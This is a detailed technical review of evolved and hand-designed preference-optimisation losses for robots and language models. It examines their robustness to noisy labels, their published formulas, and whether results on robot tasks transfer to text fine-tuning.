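Chowdhury and colleagues proved a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one and tested the method on language models. An evaluator compared each policy's responses with the preferred responses in the test data. Robust DPO had a significantly higher win rate than DPO and conservative DPO, including when Llama-2-7b was the policy and GPT-4 was the evaluator.

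This omission from the robot tests matters because robust DPO belongs to the family of losses that the search explores. It is two-step MPO with φ⁻¹(x) = log x and the increasing function g(R) = log σ(R) + εR/(1 − 2ε). Conservative DPO is outside the family because its outer function eventually decreases. Alfano and colleagues also knew the exact flip rate of every dataset, so they could have given robust DPO the correct ε.

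With a perfect correction, robust DPO would score about 3,528 on TLA, which is DPO's base score. That is below the best evolved loss's scores at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, but slightly above its 3,417 at ε = 0.3. In practice, the noisier gradient would lower robust DPO's score, and the correction does nothing for the earlier SFT stage, which also trains on the flawed labels. The evolved loss would therefore probably win at the lower noise levels and might win at ε = 0.3, but the claim that it beats all known algorithms needs a direct comparison with robust DPO.

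*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr. DPO, shows that poor SFT data can hurt DPO even when the preference data stays the same. The experiment used film reviews and added low-quality responses from an untuned GPT-2-large to the SFT data only. DPO then earned noticeably less reward for a given KL divergence from the reference policy. The difference disappeared once the divergence exceeded 10, when the policy had moved far from its poor starting point.

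### What theory predicts for noisy preferences

Im and Li ask how many wrong labels a preference loss can tolerate before the policy starts to rank new pairs incorrectly. They assume that the model represents prompts as points on a sphere in d dimensions. The points form two clusters with opposite preferred responses, and a parameter γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. If the clusters are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

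c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

as long as ε is below 1/2 by a gap of order ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N), where N is the number of pairs and c is a constant. The noise rate doesn't appear in the bound itself. With tight clusters and enough data, the error stays close to zero until ε is near one half. Closer to that point, it rises roughly linearly to 50%, which is what guessing would give.

For less concentrated data, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). Flipping 10% of labels multiplies the requirement by about 1.6, 20% by 2.8 and 30% by 6.25. Very roughly, the 1,280 TLA pairs with 30% of labels flipped would be equivalent to about 205 clean ones.

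Im and Li checked the pattern on Llama-3.1-8B with sets of statements that express particular attitudes. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels and trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC, ten runs each. Accuracy began to fall only at high noise levels for a behaviour whose positive and negative examples the model represented very differently, but much earlier for one with less separation. The three losses showed similar trends. An instruction-tuned version of the model, which separated the examples more clearly, was more robust, and a smaller model was less robust. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training and using a method such as Dr. DPO when the separation is small.

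The robot results are compatible with this, even though DPO fails on TLA at ε = 0.3, where the two agents walk in visibly different ways and a model should separate their trajectories easily. Im and Li measure whether the policy ranks two existing outputs correctly, whereas TLA measures what the policy does. DPO's ideal implied reward difference at ε = 0.3 is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which has the right sign, so the ranking is perfect. With β = 1, however, the likelihood ratio of the target agent's trajectory to the original agent's is only 2.3 times what it was under the reference policy. Such a policy can still behave much like the original agent or drift towards behaviour that appears in neither agent's data. The theory also covers only a limited number of early training steps, while the TLA agents make 12 passes over their pairs.

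### Search budget against tuning

Alfano and colleagues don't report which settings they tried when they tuned the hand-made losses. If they had tried 50 settings per loss with 25 agents each, they would have done 1,250 training runs for each loss, about one for every 52 runs in the search that produced an evolved TLA loss.

Tuning and implementation are known to affect scores. Tuning ORPO for noisy Hopper data raised its score by 191 points, and R-DPO scores 922 points below a loss that should be identical to it. The best evolved loss's 248-point lead on clean TLA data could therefore easily come from better-fitted settings. Its leads of 1,205 points at ε = 0.2 and 1,368 at ε = 0.3 are larger than either effect, and the same formula achieved both without adjustment. Better tuning of the hand-made losses might narrow those gaps but probably would not close them.

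## What did the search find, and which part of the loss produced the gain?

An MPO loss has three adjustable functions, and the search barely changed two of them. In every evolved loss for which Alfano and colleagues give a formula, φ⁻¹ is still the logarithm, which corresponds to the KL divergence, and the SFT term is still log π(τ_w) with a different weight. The outer function g changed shape when the search could alter it, and this accounts for most of the gain on mixed-quality data. With flipped labels, most of the gain appeared even with g fixed, so much of it probably came from a better balance between terms already in use.

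### Searches with a fixed outer function

In one set of searches, Alfano and colleagues fixed g to the log-sigmoid and evolved only φ⁻¹ and ψ. In the one-step class, these searches always ended close to the objective

α log π(τ_w) + λ log σ(βΔ),

which training maximises. This is CPO with adjustable weights. In the two-step class, the search returned DPO. Both results make φ⁻¹ a multiple of the logarithm, so a search over a whole space of curves came down to choosing the number β.

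The scores are consistent with the second result. The two-step losses evolved with a fixed g score within 1.2 standard errors of hand-tuned DPO on every TLA dataset. The search therefore found no better mirror map than DPO's, although the networks' design favoured the logarithm for very small probabilities.

The one-step result is harder to explain. The loss evolved at ε = 0.1 scores 3,813 at that noise level, while CPO, tuned for the same data, scores 2,967. If the two have the same formula, better tuning should have closed the 846-point gap. The gap may remain because CPO's published formula fixes the weight of the SFT term at 1, so tuning β alone can't change α relative to λ. The approximate formula may also omit an important feature of the evolved loss.

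Alfano and colleagues write that α is low and β is high in the noisy settings, and that the reverse holds for mixed-quality data. These coefficients contradict their conclusion that an SFT term helps with noise and that mixed-quality data favours losses without one, because a low α means a weak SFT term.

The scores suggest that the coefficients are the wrong way round. The fixed-g loss evolved on mixed-quality data falls to −3,967 at ε = 0.3, close to the −3,828 of SimPO, which has no SFT term. The loss evolved at ε = 0.1 doesn't collapse this way.

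A low β also limits the influence of flipped labels. The log-sigmoid pushes a pair at Δ = −2 harder than a pair at Δ = 2 by a factor of e^(2β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and only 1.2 at β = 0.1. With 30% of labels flipped, the preference term stops raising the margin once it reaches 0.85/β, which is 0.85 at β = 1 and 8.5 at β = 0.1. For noisy data one would therefore expect a high α and a low β, the opposite of what the text describes.

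### Other measures of distance

Alfano and colleagues also mention trials with f-divergences but give no scores for them. Their table does include one f-divergence baseline, f-DPO with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It replaces DPO's implied reward β log u, where u = π(τ)/π_ref(τ), with β log(2u/(1 + u)). The two rewards are similar for outputs that have become much less likely, but the second can't rise above β log 2. If an output becomes 100 times as likely, its implied reward at β = 1 is 4.61 under the KL divergence and 0.68 under Jensen-Shannon.

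This large change in the formula makes little difference to the robot:

| Loss on TLA | Base | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (KL) | 3528 ± 58 | 3082 ± 80 | 2530 ± 97 | 1519 ± 140 |
| f-DPO (Jensen-Shannon) | 3621 ± 50 | 3192 ± 76 | 2494 ± 101 | 1633 ± 123 |

The largest difference relative to its error is 93 points on the base set, about 1.2 standard errors. The Jensen-Shannon version might be slightly better, but it doesn't solve the problem of flipped labels.

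In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue that some faults of DPO remain under any divergence. They study losses of the form f(μ(u_w) − μ(u_l)), where u_w and u_l are the probability ratios of the chosen and rejected outputs, μ is any increasing function, and f has at most one dip. The family covers DPO, IPO, f-DPO and any two-step MPO loss that keeps the logarithm, whatever increasing g it uses.

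Hu and colleagues considered a reference policy that is already ideal for some prompts and poor for others. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any loss in this family that improves the poor responses also makes the ideal ones worse, because it applies the same penalty everywhere. They also proved that no setting of the penalty makes the policy match the judge's preferences in proportion, and illustrated this with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a very weak penalty, DPO, IPO and f-DPO with the Jensen-Shannon divergence all put nearly all the probability on the best response.

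Hu and colleagues' proposed remedy, EXPO, changes the penalty term and leaves the logarithm in place. One version adds −log σ(Δ) to a term that trains the model to imitate responses sampled from the reference policy. CPO is nearly the same, but it trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. Hu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on HH-RLHF. With GPT-4 as the judge, EXPO's responses beat the chosen responses more often than DPO's or IPO's did.

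They left f-DPO out of this test because of the same finding by Wang and colleagues that Alfano and colleagues cite in favour of the KL divergence. These two papers therefore don't provide independent evidence for the KL divergence on language models. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) doesn't settle the matter either, because it evolves mirror maps for maths and code tasks, not for preference pairs.

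### What learning the outer function adds

The next table shows the best score in each category, so the loss varies from row to row. The last column gives the share of the total improvement over hand-made losses that the search achieved with g still fixed.

| TLA dataset | Best hand-made | Best evolved, g fixed | Best evolved, g learned | Share with g fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3683 | 3789 | 3931 | 43% |
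| Mixed-quality | 3117 | 3210 | 3627 | 18% |
| ε = 0.1 | 3192 | 3813 | 3834 | 97% |
| ε = 0.2 | 2530 | 3280 | 3735 | 62% |
| ε = 0.3 | 2049 | 3279 | 3417 | 90% |

Learning g clearly helps on mixed-quality data, where it adds 417 points to the best score. Its contribution under noise is less certain. The best scores in the table support Alfano and colleagues' claim that learning g improves performance in every dataset setting. But when both searches ran at ε = 0.1, the fixed-g loss scored 89 points higher on that data than the learned-g loss, a gap of slightly more than one standard error. At ε = 0.3, the fixed-g loss scored about 1,500 points higher.

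One of the fixed-g scores may also be wrong. The same loss scores 3,280 ± 83 at ε = 0.2 and 3,279 ± 83 at ε = 0.3, although every other evolved loss drops by at least 318 points between those noise levels. If someone copied one entry into the other column, the share in one of the last two rows is wrong. The result at ε = 0.1 doesn't depend on either entry.

The two-step class gives more consistent evidence for g:

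| Two-step loss | Base | Mixed-quality | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved on mixed-quality data, g fixed | 3595 | 2785 | 3197 | 2487 | 1687 |
| Evolved on mixed-quality data, g learned | 3736 | 3202 | 3488 | 2992 | 2253 |
| Evolved at ε = 0.1, g fixed | 3551 | 2784 | 3190 | 2552 | 1569 |
| Evolved at ε = 0.1, g learned | 3701 | 3178 | 3490 | 2886 | 2074 |

Learning g raises all ten scores, by between 141 and 566 points. The two-step losses have no SFT term, so rebalancing that term can't explain their gains. Each two-step loss still scores below its one-step counterpart on the kind of data it evolved on. Alfano and colleagues suggest that this is because the one-step search can adjust the SFT term. The training schedule is another possible reason. DPO makes ten passes of SFT and two with the preference loss, and if two-step MPO does the same, g is used in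 only a sixth of the updates.

None of the searches fully isolates the effect of g, because φ⁻¹ could change whenever g could. The paper also gives no formulas for the two-step losses with a learned g. A search over g with φ⁻¹ fixed as the logarithm would measure how much changing the mirror map contributes to the gain. Judging by the available formulas, it contributes little.

### The two published formulas

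Alfano and colleagues give simplified versions of two one-step losses with a learned g. The loss evolved on mixed-quality data is

0.82 log π(τ_w) + 1.7Δ + 0.33Δ² + 0.36Δ³,

and the loss evolved at ε = 0.3 is

0.82 log π(τ_w) + max(1.39Δ², 0.12Δ).

The appendix labels both as losses, but as written here, training must maximise them. Minimising them would make the preference terms favour the rejected output.

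The slope of a preference term with respect to Δ is how strongly the term pushes a pair. For the mixed-quality formula, the slope is 1.7 + 0.66Δ + 1.08Δ², which has a minimum of about 1.6. The term therefore increases everywhere, as the theory requires.

When Δ is negative, the noisy formula decreases as Δ rises towards zero. The square is positive and 0.12Δ is negative, so the maximum selects the square. If the policy ranked a pair the wrong way round, this term would push the margin further in the wrong direction. The networks in the search can't represent such a function, so the printed formula must differ from the evolved one.

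The likely explanation is that the square should apply only to positive Δ, since the networks use (x₊)², not x², as an activation function. If the formula means 1.39(Δ₊)², its preference term is zero for every negative Δ. This matches Alfano and colleagues' statement that the loss optimises only the SFT term when the chosen output is less likely than the rejected one. They may instead have meant 0.12Δ to apply when Δ is negative, which would give a slope of 0.12 there, but taking a maximum doesn't produce that. Both versions of the paper print the plain square, so only the code or the evolved weights could settle the question.

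| Preference term | Slope at Δ = −2 | Slope at Δ = 2 | Slope at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log σ(Δ), as in CPO with β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Evolved on mixed-quality data | 4.70 | 7.34 | 21.62 |
| Evolved at ε = 0.3, with (Δ₊)² | 0 | 5.56 | 11.12 |
| Evolved at ε = 0.3, as printed | −5.56 | 5.56 | 11.12 |

If the square in the mixed-quality formula is also restricted to positive Δ, its slope at −2 becomes 6.02, which is still below the slope at 2.

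Because the training program limits the gradient norm, the absolute sizes of the gradients matter less than how they vary from pair to pair. The log-sigmoid's gradient is concentrated on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, while both evolved terms have larger gradients on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

### Why this could help with flipped labels

Alfano and colleagues attribute the gains to the evolved losses continuing to optimise a pair after the chosen trajectory has become more likely than the rejected one. In their gradient plots, ORPO and SimPO stop separating such pairs, so the rejected trajectories never become very unlikely.

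The slopes may also explain the results on noisy data, although no experiment in the paper tests this directly. Once the policy favours the target agent's trajectories, the flipped pairs have negative margins, where the log-sigmoid pushes hardest. With seven correct pairs at Δ = 2 and three flipped pairs at Δ = −2, the flipped pairs together push 3.2 times as hard as the correct ones under the log-sigmoid. Under the mixed-quality formula, they push 27% as hard, and under the noisy formula with (Δ₊)², their preference term has no effect.

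To separate the influence of labels from the rest of a loss, one can split any g into two parts:

- a label-dependent part, [g(Δ) − g(−Δ)]/2, which changes sign when someone flips the label;
- a label-blind part, [g(Δ) + g(−Δ)]/2, which stays the same.

If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the average preference term for a pair is

(1 − 2ε) × (label-dependent part) + (label-blind part).

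Noise shrinks only the label-dependent part, so the label-blind part becomes relatively more important as noise increases:

| Preference term | Label-dependent part | Label-blind part | Effect of the label-blind part |
|---|---|---|---|
| log σ(Δ) | Δ/2 | −log(2 cosh(Δ/2)) | pulls the margin towards zero |
| Linear, Δ | Δ | 0 | none |
| Mixed-quality formula | 1.7Δ + 0.36Δ³ | 0.33Δ² | widens the existing margin |
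| Noisy formula with (Δ₊)² | about 0.70Δ·\|Δ\| | about 0.70Δ² | widens the existing margin |

With the log-sigmoid, the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the label limits the margin, and noise tightens that limit. A loss ℓ has no such limit if ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) is constant. When a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the average of such a loss is (1 − 2ε)ℓ(Δ) plus a constant, so the flips weaken the gradient but don't change its direction as long as ε is below one half. The simplest example is a straight line.

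Alfano and colleagues tested a straight line under the name Linear Preference Optimization (LPO). It maximises

λ log π(τ_w) − log π(τ_l),

which equals Δ plus an SFT term with weight λ − 1. LPO is also the limit of SLiC-HF as its threshold δ becomes infinite. They include a third loss of this type, RRHF, whose preference term stops as soon as the chosen output is the likelier one on average per step.

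| Loss on TLA | Where the preference term stops | Base | Mixed-quality | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Δ = 0 | 2789 ± 285 | 2245 ± 134 | 1730 ± 442 | 749 ± 498 | 330 ± 552 |
| SLiC-HF | Δ = δ | 3255 ± 66 | 2478 ± 54 | 2329 ± 289 | 1964 ± 116 | 1135 ± 224 |
| LPO | never | 3774 ± 102 | 2841 ± 46 | 3617 ± 69 | 2705 ± 370 | 1569 ± 156 |

The scores rise in every column as the preference term acts for longer. At ε = 0.1, LPO beats the best hand-made baseline by 425 points without using an evolved curve. That is about two thirds of the best evolved loss's lead over that baseline. LPO also beats SLiC-HF by 1,288 points, even though SLiC-HF gives the same gradients when δ is large enough. The two scores should have been close if the tuning of SLiC-HF had included such values, so at least one hand-made baseline was probably far from its best settings.

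However, pushing indefinitely isn't enough on its own. On mixed-quality data, LPO scores below SimPO and IPO. At ε = 0.3, it falls to 1,569, below both plain SFT (2,049) and the untrained agent (1,700).

Part of the reason may be that only LPO's preference term has the symmetry. With 30% of the labels flipped, LPO's average push is 0.7λ − 0.3 on a target trajectory and 0.3λ − 0.7 on an original one. If λ is above 2.33, LPO raises the probability of both kinds and so partly imitates the wrong agent. If λ is lower, it keeps pushing the original trajectories down without limit. With 10% of the labels flipped (ε = 0.1), the crossover is at λ = 9, so λ can be much larger before LPO starts to imitate the wrong agent.

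A finite dataset makes this harder. The average label-dependent push at ε = 0.3 is half what it is at ε = 0.1 (0.4 against 0.8), but each flipped pair still pushes with full strength. The symmetry removes the bias from random flips but not this extra variance. The noisy evolved loss also reduces the variance, because pairs with negative margins don't contribute to its preference term.

### Does an increasing outer function guarantee the right order?

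Alfano and colleagues justify any increasing g with the classification argument described earlier. That argument compares an implied reward difference R only with −R, but training can end at some other value.

In the one-step losses, R is Δ. If a judge prefers an output with probability p, the expected preference term is the formula above with 2p − 1 in place of 1 − 2ε, because a judge who disagrees with the majority has the same effect as a flipped label. With the log-sigmoid, this term peaks at a larger margin when the preference is stronger, at Δ = 0.41 for p = 0.6 and Δ = 2.20 for p = 0.9.

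With the mixed-quality formula, the expected preference term is

(2p − 1)(1.7Δ + 0.36Δ³) + 0.33Δ².

For any p above one half, this grows without limit as Δ increases. A preference held by 60% of judges and one held by 90% both favour an infinite margin, so the policy doesn't learn how strong the preference is. If the judges are evenly split, the first part vanishes and the remaining 0.33Δ² rewards a large margin in either direction, so the policy would learn a strong preference that no judge expressed.

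The policy can also rank the two outputs in the wrong order. For p = 0.55, the expected preference term has a local peak at Δ = −5.84 and a valley at Δ = −0.27. If training starts with Δ below −0.27, gradient ascent on this term leads to the local peak, where the policy strongly favours the output that most judges reject. The local peak disappears once p exceeds about 0.62, so random flips at ε = 0.3 (p = 0.7) don't create it.

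The noisy formula is more fragile. With (Δ₊)², the expected preference term for a negative margin is (1 − p) · 1.39Δ², which grows as the margin becomes more negative. Unless the labels are unanimous, this term pushes a policy that starts with the wrong order further from the right one.

If f = −g is convex and slopes downwards at zero, the expected loss is also convex and slopes towards the correct side, so gradient descent can't get stuck on the wrong side. The logistic and linear losses meet this condition. The original argument comes from Tang and colleagues, whose framework Hu and colleagues describe as using convex functions. The two evolved losses are not convex, so their order depends on where training starts.

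This matters for TLA because training starts from the original agent, which probably assigns a higher probability to its own way of walking than to the target agent's. If so, correctly labelled pairs would start with negative margins and flipped pairs with positive ones. Under the noisy formula, the preference term at first strengthens the flipped pairs, and only the SFT term can reverse the order.

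A simplified calculation shows how small the initial margin has to be. It treats all trajectories from the same agent as equally likely and lets each type's log-probability change independently. If the original trajectories start with a lead of D, the target's relative log-probability changes at a rate of about 0.33 − 1.67D when ε = 0.3. The SFT term prevails only if D is below about 0.2, or below about 1.2 when ε = 0.1. The evolved loss reached 3,417 at ε = 0.3, so either the starting margins were small or the robot's shared policy network made the order easier to reverse than it is in this calculation.

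Once the policy ranks a pair correctly, very little limits the margin. At Δ = 4, the mixed-quality formula's preference term has a slope of 21.6, compared with 0.82 for the SFT term. On clean data, the SFT term doesn't push up the original agent's trajectories because they never appear as the chosen output. With 30% of labels flipped, it pushes them up with an average strength of 0.25, but the opposing push grows with the margin. The SFT term helps keep the chosen outputs likely, but it can't give the objective a finite optimum.

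DPO has a milder form of the same problem. When each pair has only one label, as in many public datasets, the preference looks unanimous and the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Hu and colleagues show that the minimiser of any f-DPO loss then doesn't depend on the reference policy. Trained models still resemble the reference policy because of implicit constraints such as early stopping and weight decay. But DPO's push fades to 0.02 at Δ = 4 when β = 1, while the push from the evolved losses keeps growing, so the stopping point matters more for them.

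Training with the evolved losses on TLA stops after 12 passes, and the limit on the gradient norm keeps each update small. The search scored every policy at that point, so it did not penalise a loss that would ruin the policy after 20 passes.

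## Do losses found on control tasks transfer to language models?

A loss that evolved on simulated robots might itself train language models well. If it doesn't, people might still learn something from it that helps them design a better loss by hand. Alfano and colleagues first claimed that the losses themselves transfer, but the latest version of their paper relies mainly on the claim that the lessons do. In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, the language-model result comes from an algorithm they designed "based on the insights gained from our MuJoCo experiments" (MuJoCo is the family of simulated-robot tasks).

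The hand-designed losses beat the baselines on most measures. It is much less certain that the robot tasks explain the improvement, because scores on those tasks poorly predicted which variant would work best on text.

### The evolved losses on text

In the first version of the paper, from November 2024, a loss discovered on the robot tasks outperformed ORPO when each was used to fine-tune a language model on mixed-quality data. This tested transfer directly, on text that was of mixed quality like the robot data.

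Later versions report less favourable results. Evolved losses with a learned outer function g did poorly on language models, and those with g fixed to the log-sigmoid only matched CPO. These findings don't contradict the first version, where g was always the log-sigmoid, but they affect how to interpret its win over ORPO. The later one-step searches with a fixed g all ended close to CPO, which Xu and colleagues had designed for machine translation, and the two-step searches returned DPO. If the first version's loss was also close to CPO or DPO, it beat ORPO with a formula that already existed for language models.

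The losses with a learned g are the ones that set the best records on TLA, so their failure on text matters more. Alfano and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The preference data cover only a sparse sample of possible responses.
- The losses over-optimise, pushing the policy too far on the pairs it has.
- The search shaped the losses only for log-probabilities between −14 and −8, where the robot trajectories lie.

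An intermediate version of the paper includes figures that help to check the last explanation. At the end of a text run with ORPO, the chosen responses had a log-probability of −0.61 and the rejected ones −2.98. These must be averages per token, since a response of several hundred tokens would have a total in the negative hundreds. Both values are far outside the range from −14 to −8.

The mismatch affects φ⁻¹ more than the simplified formulas suggest. For robot trajectories, log x and log(x/(1 − x)) are practically equal, so the search could not tell which mixture of the two was better. At a log-probability of −0.61, the probability x is 0.54, and the slope of the log-odds is 2.2 times that of the logarithm. Other parts of the network that hardly mattered on the robot also start to matter. At x = 0.54, the slope of a cube-root unit is more than a quarter of a logarithm unit's. An evolved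 φ⁻¹ that behaves like a logarithm on the robot can therefore behave differently on text.

However, the fixed-g losses also had an evolved φ⁻¹, and they matched CPO, which suggests that g is the main problem. The input to g is the margin Δ, and two values between −14 and −8 can differ by at most 6, so the shape of g was not tested on robot trajectories at larger margins.

Over-optimisation could take the policy there. In the simplified formula evolved on mixed-quality data, the preference term pushes about 11 times as hard as the SFT term at ORPO's final margin of 2.37, and about 140 times as hard at a margin of 10. These figures assume that the loss receives per-token averages. If it instead receives totals over 300-token responses, a per-token margin of 2.37 becomes 711, and the preference term pushes more than 600,000 times as hard as the SFT term.

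Sparse coverage can't be the whole explanation, because CPO learns from equally sparse data, but it makes a loss that never stops lowering the rejected response's probability more dangerous. A TLA dataset contains 2,560 trajectories from two walking agents, and the test is to walk again on the same robot. In a text dataset, each of several thousand prompts has two responses, and the test uses different prompts. The probability taken from a rejected response can move to responses that nobody has rated. Alfano and colleagues make the related point that offline methods in general are sensitive to distribution shift, especially when the preference data lack diversity.

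The length of training also changed. On TLA, the search scored every policy after 7,680 updates of two pairs each. The text experiments used batches of 64 pairs, so one pass over 7,000 pairs takes about 110 updates. They also trained the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adjusts small added matrices. The search did not select losses for so few updates or for LoRA.

### CoLPO, a loss built from the lesson

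The lesson that Alfano and colleagues drew from the robots was to keep optimising a pair after the chosen output has become more likely than the rejected one. In the intermediate version, they turned it into a hand-written loss called Constrained Linear Preference Optimization (CoLPO). With the settings they used, training maximises

log π(τ_w) + 0.5 · [min(Δ, 0) + min(Δ, 5)]

whenever log π(τ_w) is above −1, and log π(τ_w) alone otherwise.

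The expression in brackets raises the margin until it reaches 5. The condition on log π(τ_w) addresses the DPO problem described earlier, in which the margin grows while both outputs become less likely. If the average probability of a token in the chosen response falls below about 0.37, the preference terms switch off and the model is trained only to imitate the chosen response until that probability recovers.

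The researchers fine-tuned gemma-7b, a Google language model with about 7 billion parameters, for three passes over dpo-mix-7k, a public set of about 7,000 preference pairs. They then measured how often another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, chose the fine-tuned model's answer over GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts.

| Loss | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
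|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | 16.8 ± 1.3 | 13.2 | 3016 |
| ORPO | 24.5 ± 1.5 | 19.3 | 1679 |
| CPO | 26.0 ± 1.5 | 21.1 | 1623 |
| CoLPO | 31.9 ± 1.7 | 24.0 | 2391 |

Model judges tend to favour longer answers, so the length-controlled rate estimates what the result would be if the compared answers had equal length. CoLPO's answers were 47% longer than CPO's on average. Its lead over CPO is 6.0 points on the raw rate and 2.9 after the correction, so about half of the apparent gain is associated with length, and the rest may be real. The standard errors reported for the corrected rates (0.2 to 0.3) are five to eight times smaller than those for the raw rates on the same answers, so they probably leave out some of the uncertainty in the correction.

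CoLPO's lead over CPO and ORPO fits the lesson, since the preference terms of both baselines fade as the margin grows. Its lead over SLiC-HF doesn't. Alfano and colleagues gave SLiC-HF the same cutoff of 5, so, if both losses measure the margin per token, SLiC-HF also keeps optimising well past zero. Yet it finished well behind the other losses, 15 points below CoLPO. CoLPO differs from SLiC-HF in having a condition on the chosen response and a stronger push when Δ is negative. The condition is the likelier cause of the gap, and it addresses a problem that researchers already knew from DPO on language models. LPO, the loss closest to CoLPO in the robot experiments, did well on TLA without such a condition.

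The final log-probabilities also show what continued optimisation did to the model:

| Loss | Chosen, per token | Rejected, per token | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.61 (probability 0.54) | −2.98 (0.05) | 2.37 |
| CoLPO | −1.17 (probability 0.31) | −11.38 (0.00001) | 10.21 |

Alfano and colleagues cite these numbers as evidence that CoLPO lowers the probability of rejected responses and keeps that of chosen responses high. The numbers clearly support the first claim, but chosen responses ended up less likely under CoLPO than under ORPO. The average margin is also above 5 and the average chosen log-probability below −1, both beyond CoLPO's limits. Its preference terms must therefore have been inactive on many pairs by then, unless a few extreme pairs dominate the averages. So CoLPO is a test of a strong but bounded push, unlike the evolved losses, whose push grows with the margin.

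The baselines may have performed below their best because all four losses used the same learning rate and the same β of 0.5. If β is the weight λ in ORPO, 0.5 is at least twice the value Hong and colleagues used for their main models. The comparison covers only losses that need no separate SFT stage, so it leaves out DPO.

### TA-MPO, a gradual change from imitation to preference

The latest version uses a different hand-built loss, Temporally-Aware Mirror Preference Optimization (TA-MPO). Let t be the share of training completed. Alfano and colleagues define a family of objectives to maximise,

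(1 − α(t)) · ψ(π(τ_w)) + α(t) · g(φ⁻¹(π(τ_w)) − φ⁻¹(π(τ_l))),

where the schedule α(t) increases with t and stays between 0 and 1. Early in training the first term dominates and the model mostly imitates. Later the preference term takes over. For the language-model test, the imitation term is ordinary SFT and the preference term comes from SimPO. Because SimPO divides by response length, this version falls outside the mirror-map theorem when lengths vary.

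The loss combines SFT and SimPO because, on TLA, SimPO did best of the hand-made losses on clean data and losses with an SFT term were more robust to noise. A schedule that starts with SFT and ends with SimPO might have the strengths of both. It could also share SimPO's weakness with flipped labels, since the SFT term is weakest at the end of training.

The idea is also close to the usual practice of running SFT before preference training. TA-MPO blends the two stages, and if α jumped from 0 to 1 partway through training, it would be SFT followed by SimPO.

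SimPO's target lead γ determines how far the lesson about continued optimisation applies to the loss. The push on a pair has strength βσ(γ − βΔ), where Δ is measured per token, so a larger γ keeps the push strong for longer as Δ grows. The next table compares SimPO with the other losses. The SimPO row uses example values of β = 1 and γ = 5, and the SLiC-HF row assumes a preference weight of 0.5.

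| Preference term | Push at Δ = −2 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved on mixed-quality data | 4.70 | 7.34 | 21.6 | 116 |
| CoLPO, chosen log-probability above −1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| SLiC-HF, cutoff 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| SimPO | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.007 |
| log σ(Δ) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

Only one idea in the two hand-built losses comes from the evolved loss, which is not to stop pushing too soon. Their curves differ from the evolved one, since both push hardest when the pair is in the wrong order, as DPO does, and both eventually stop pushing. SimPO already had a way to adjust when the pushing stops, and Meng and colleagues had designed it for language models.

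Alfano and colleagues also varied γ and the SFT term in an ablation. This helps identify which part of TA-MPO matters on text, but it can't show whether the robot experiments were needed to find that part.

### How TA-MPO compares with DPO

For the main test, Alfano and colleagues fine-tuned gemma-7b and Mistral-7B on two datasets of about 7,000 pairs each. They again used AlpacaEval, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. They tried three schedules, including a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises fastest in the middle.

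In three combinations of model and data, the sigmoid schedule had win rates of 35.4%, 39.4% and 41.6%, against 30.7%, 37.9% and 32.8% for DPO, which gives leads of 4.7, 1.5 and 8.8 points. With 805 prompts, each lead has a standard error of about 2.4 points from the sampling of prompts, if the two sets of results are independent. The 8.8-point lead is clearly outside that error, the 4.7-point lead is about two standard errors, and the 1.5-point lead could easily be due to chance. The true errors may be somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same prompts and a hard prompt lowers both scores.

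Those errors don't include differences between training runs. In Li's comparison of DPO variants, DPO's score varied by more than 2 points from run to run, though on mathematics problems and with a smaller model. If each score here has a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of each lead rises to about 3.7, and only the largest lead still exceeds two standard errors. Under the same assumption, the average lead across the three combinations is 5.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.1. That is reasonable evidence that this schedule beats this DPO baseline on the raw win rate.

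Picking the best of several schedules would inflate its score a little. If three schedules were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1.7 points, the top scorer on a single test would, on average, score about 1.4 points above its true level. That is nearly as large as the smallest lead over DPO but much smaller than the largest.

Length control weakens the result for one combination, where DPO scores 31.0% and the sigmoid schedule 29.1%, so the ranking of the two methods there depends on the measure. CoLPO's results also shrank after length control. A loss that keeps pushing preferred and rejected answers apart might lengthen answers, but length alone doesn't determine the result, since SLiC-HF wrote the longest answers in the CoLPO test and won least often.

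The methods also did not all train with the same learning rate or for the same number of passes. This is defensible, because different losses have gradients of different sizes, so a setting that suits one may ruin another. But a fair comparison then requires similar effort to tune each method. On the robot benchmark, DPO went from behind ORPO to ahead of it on most TLA datasets once it had its own settings. A lead of 5 points on AlpacaEval could therefore come from the loss, the schedule, the learning rate or the amount of training.

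Alfano and colleagues say in their abstract that TA-MPO significantly outperforms the baselines, but in their introduction they call its results "promising". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. In the version of the abstract on the conference's poster page, they call the robot tasks "much simpler benchmarks" and the algorithm "novel". The published abstract leaves out "much" and "novel".

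### Do robot scores predict text scores?

If the robots are a useful testing ground, losses that do better on them should also tend to do better on text. Alfano and colleagues tested the three TA-MPO schedules on both TLA and language models, which allows a direct check. The schedules' ranking on language models was the reverse of their ranking on TLA, so using TLA to choose a schedule for a language model would have meant choosing the worst of the three.

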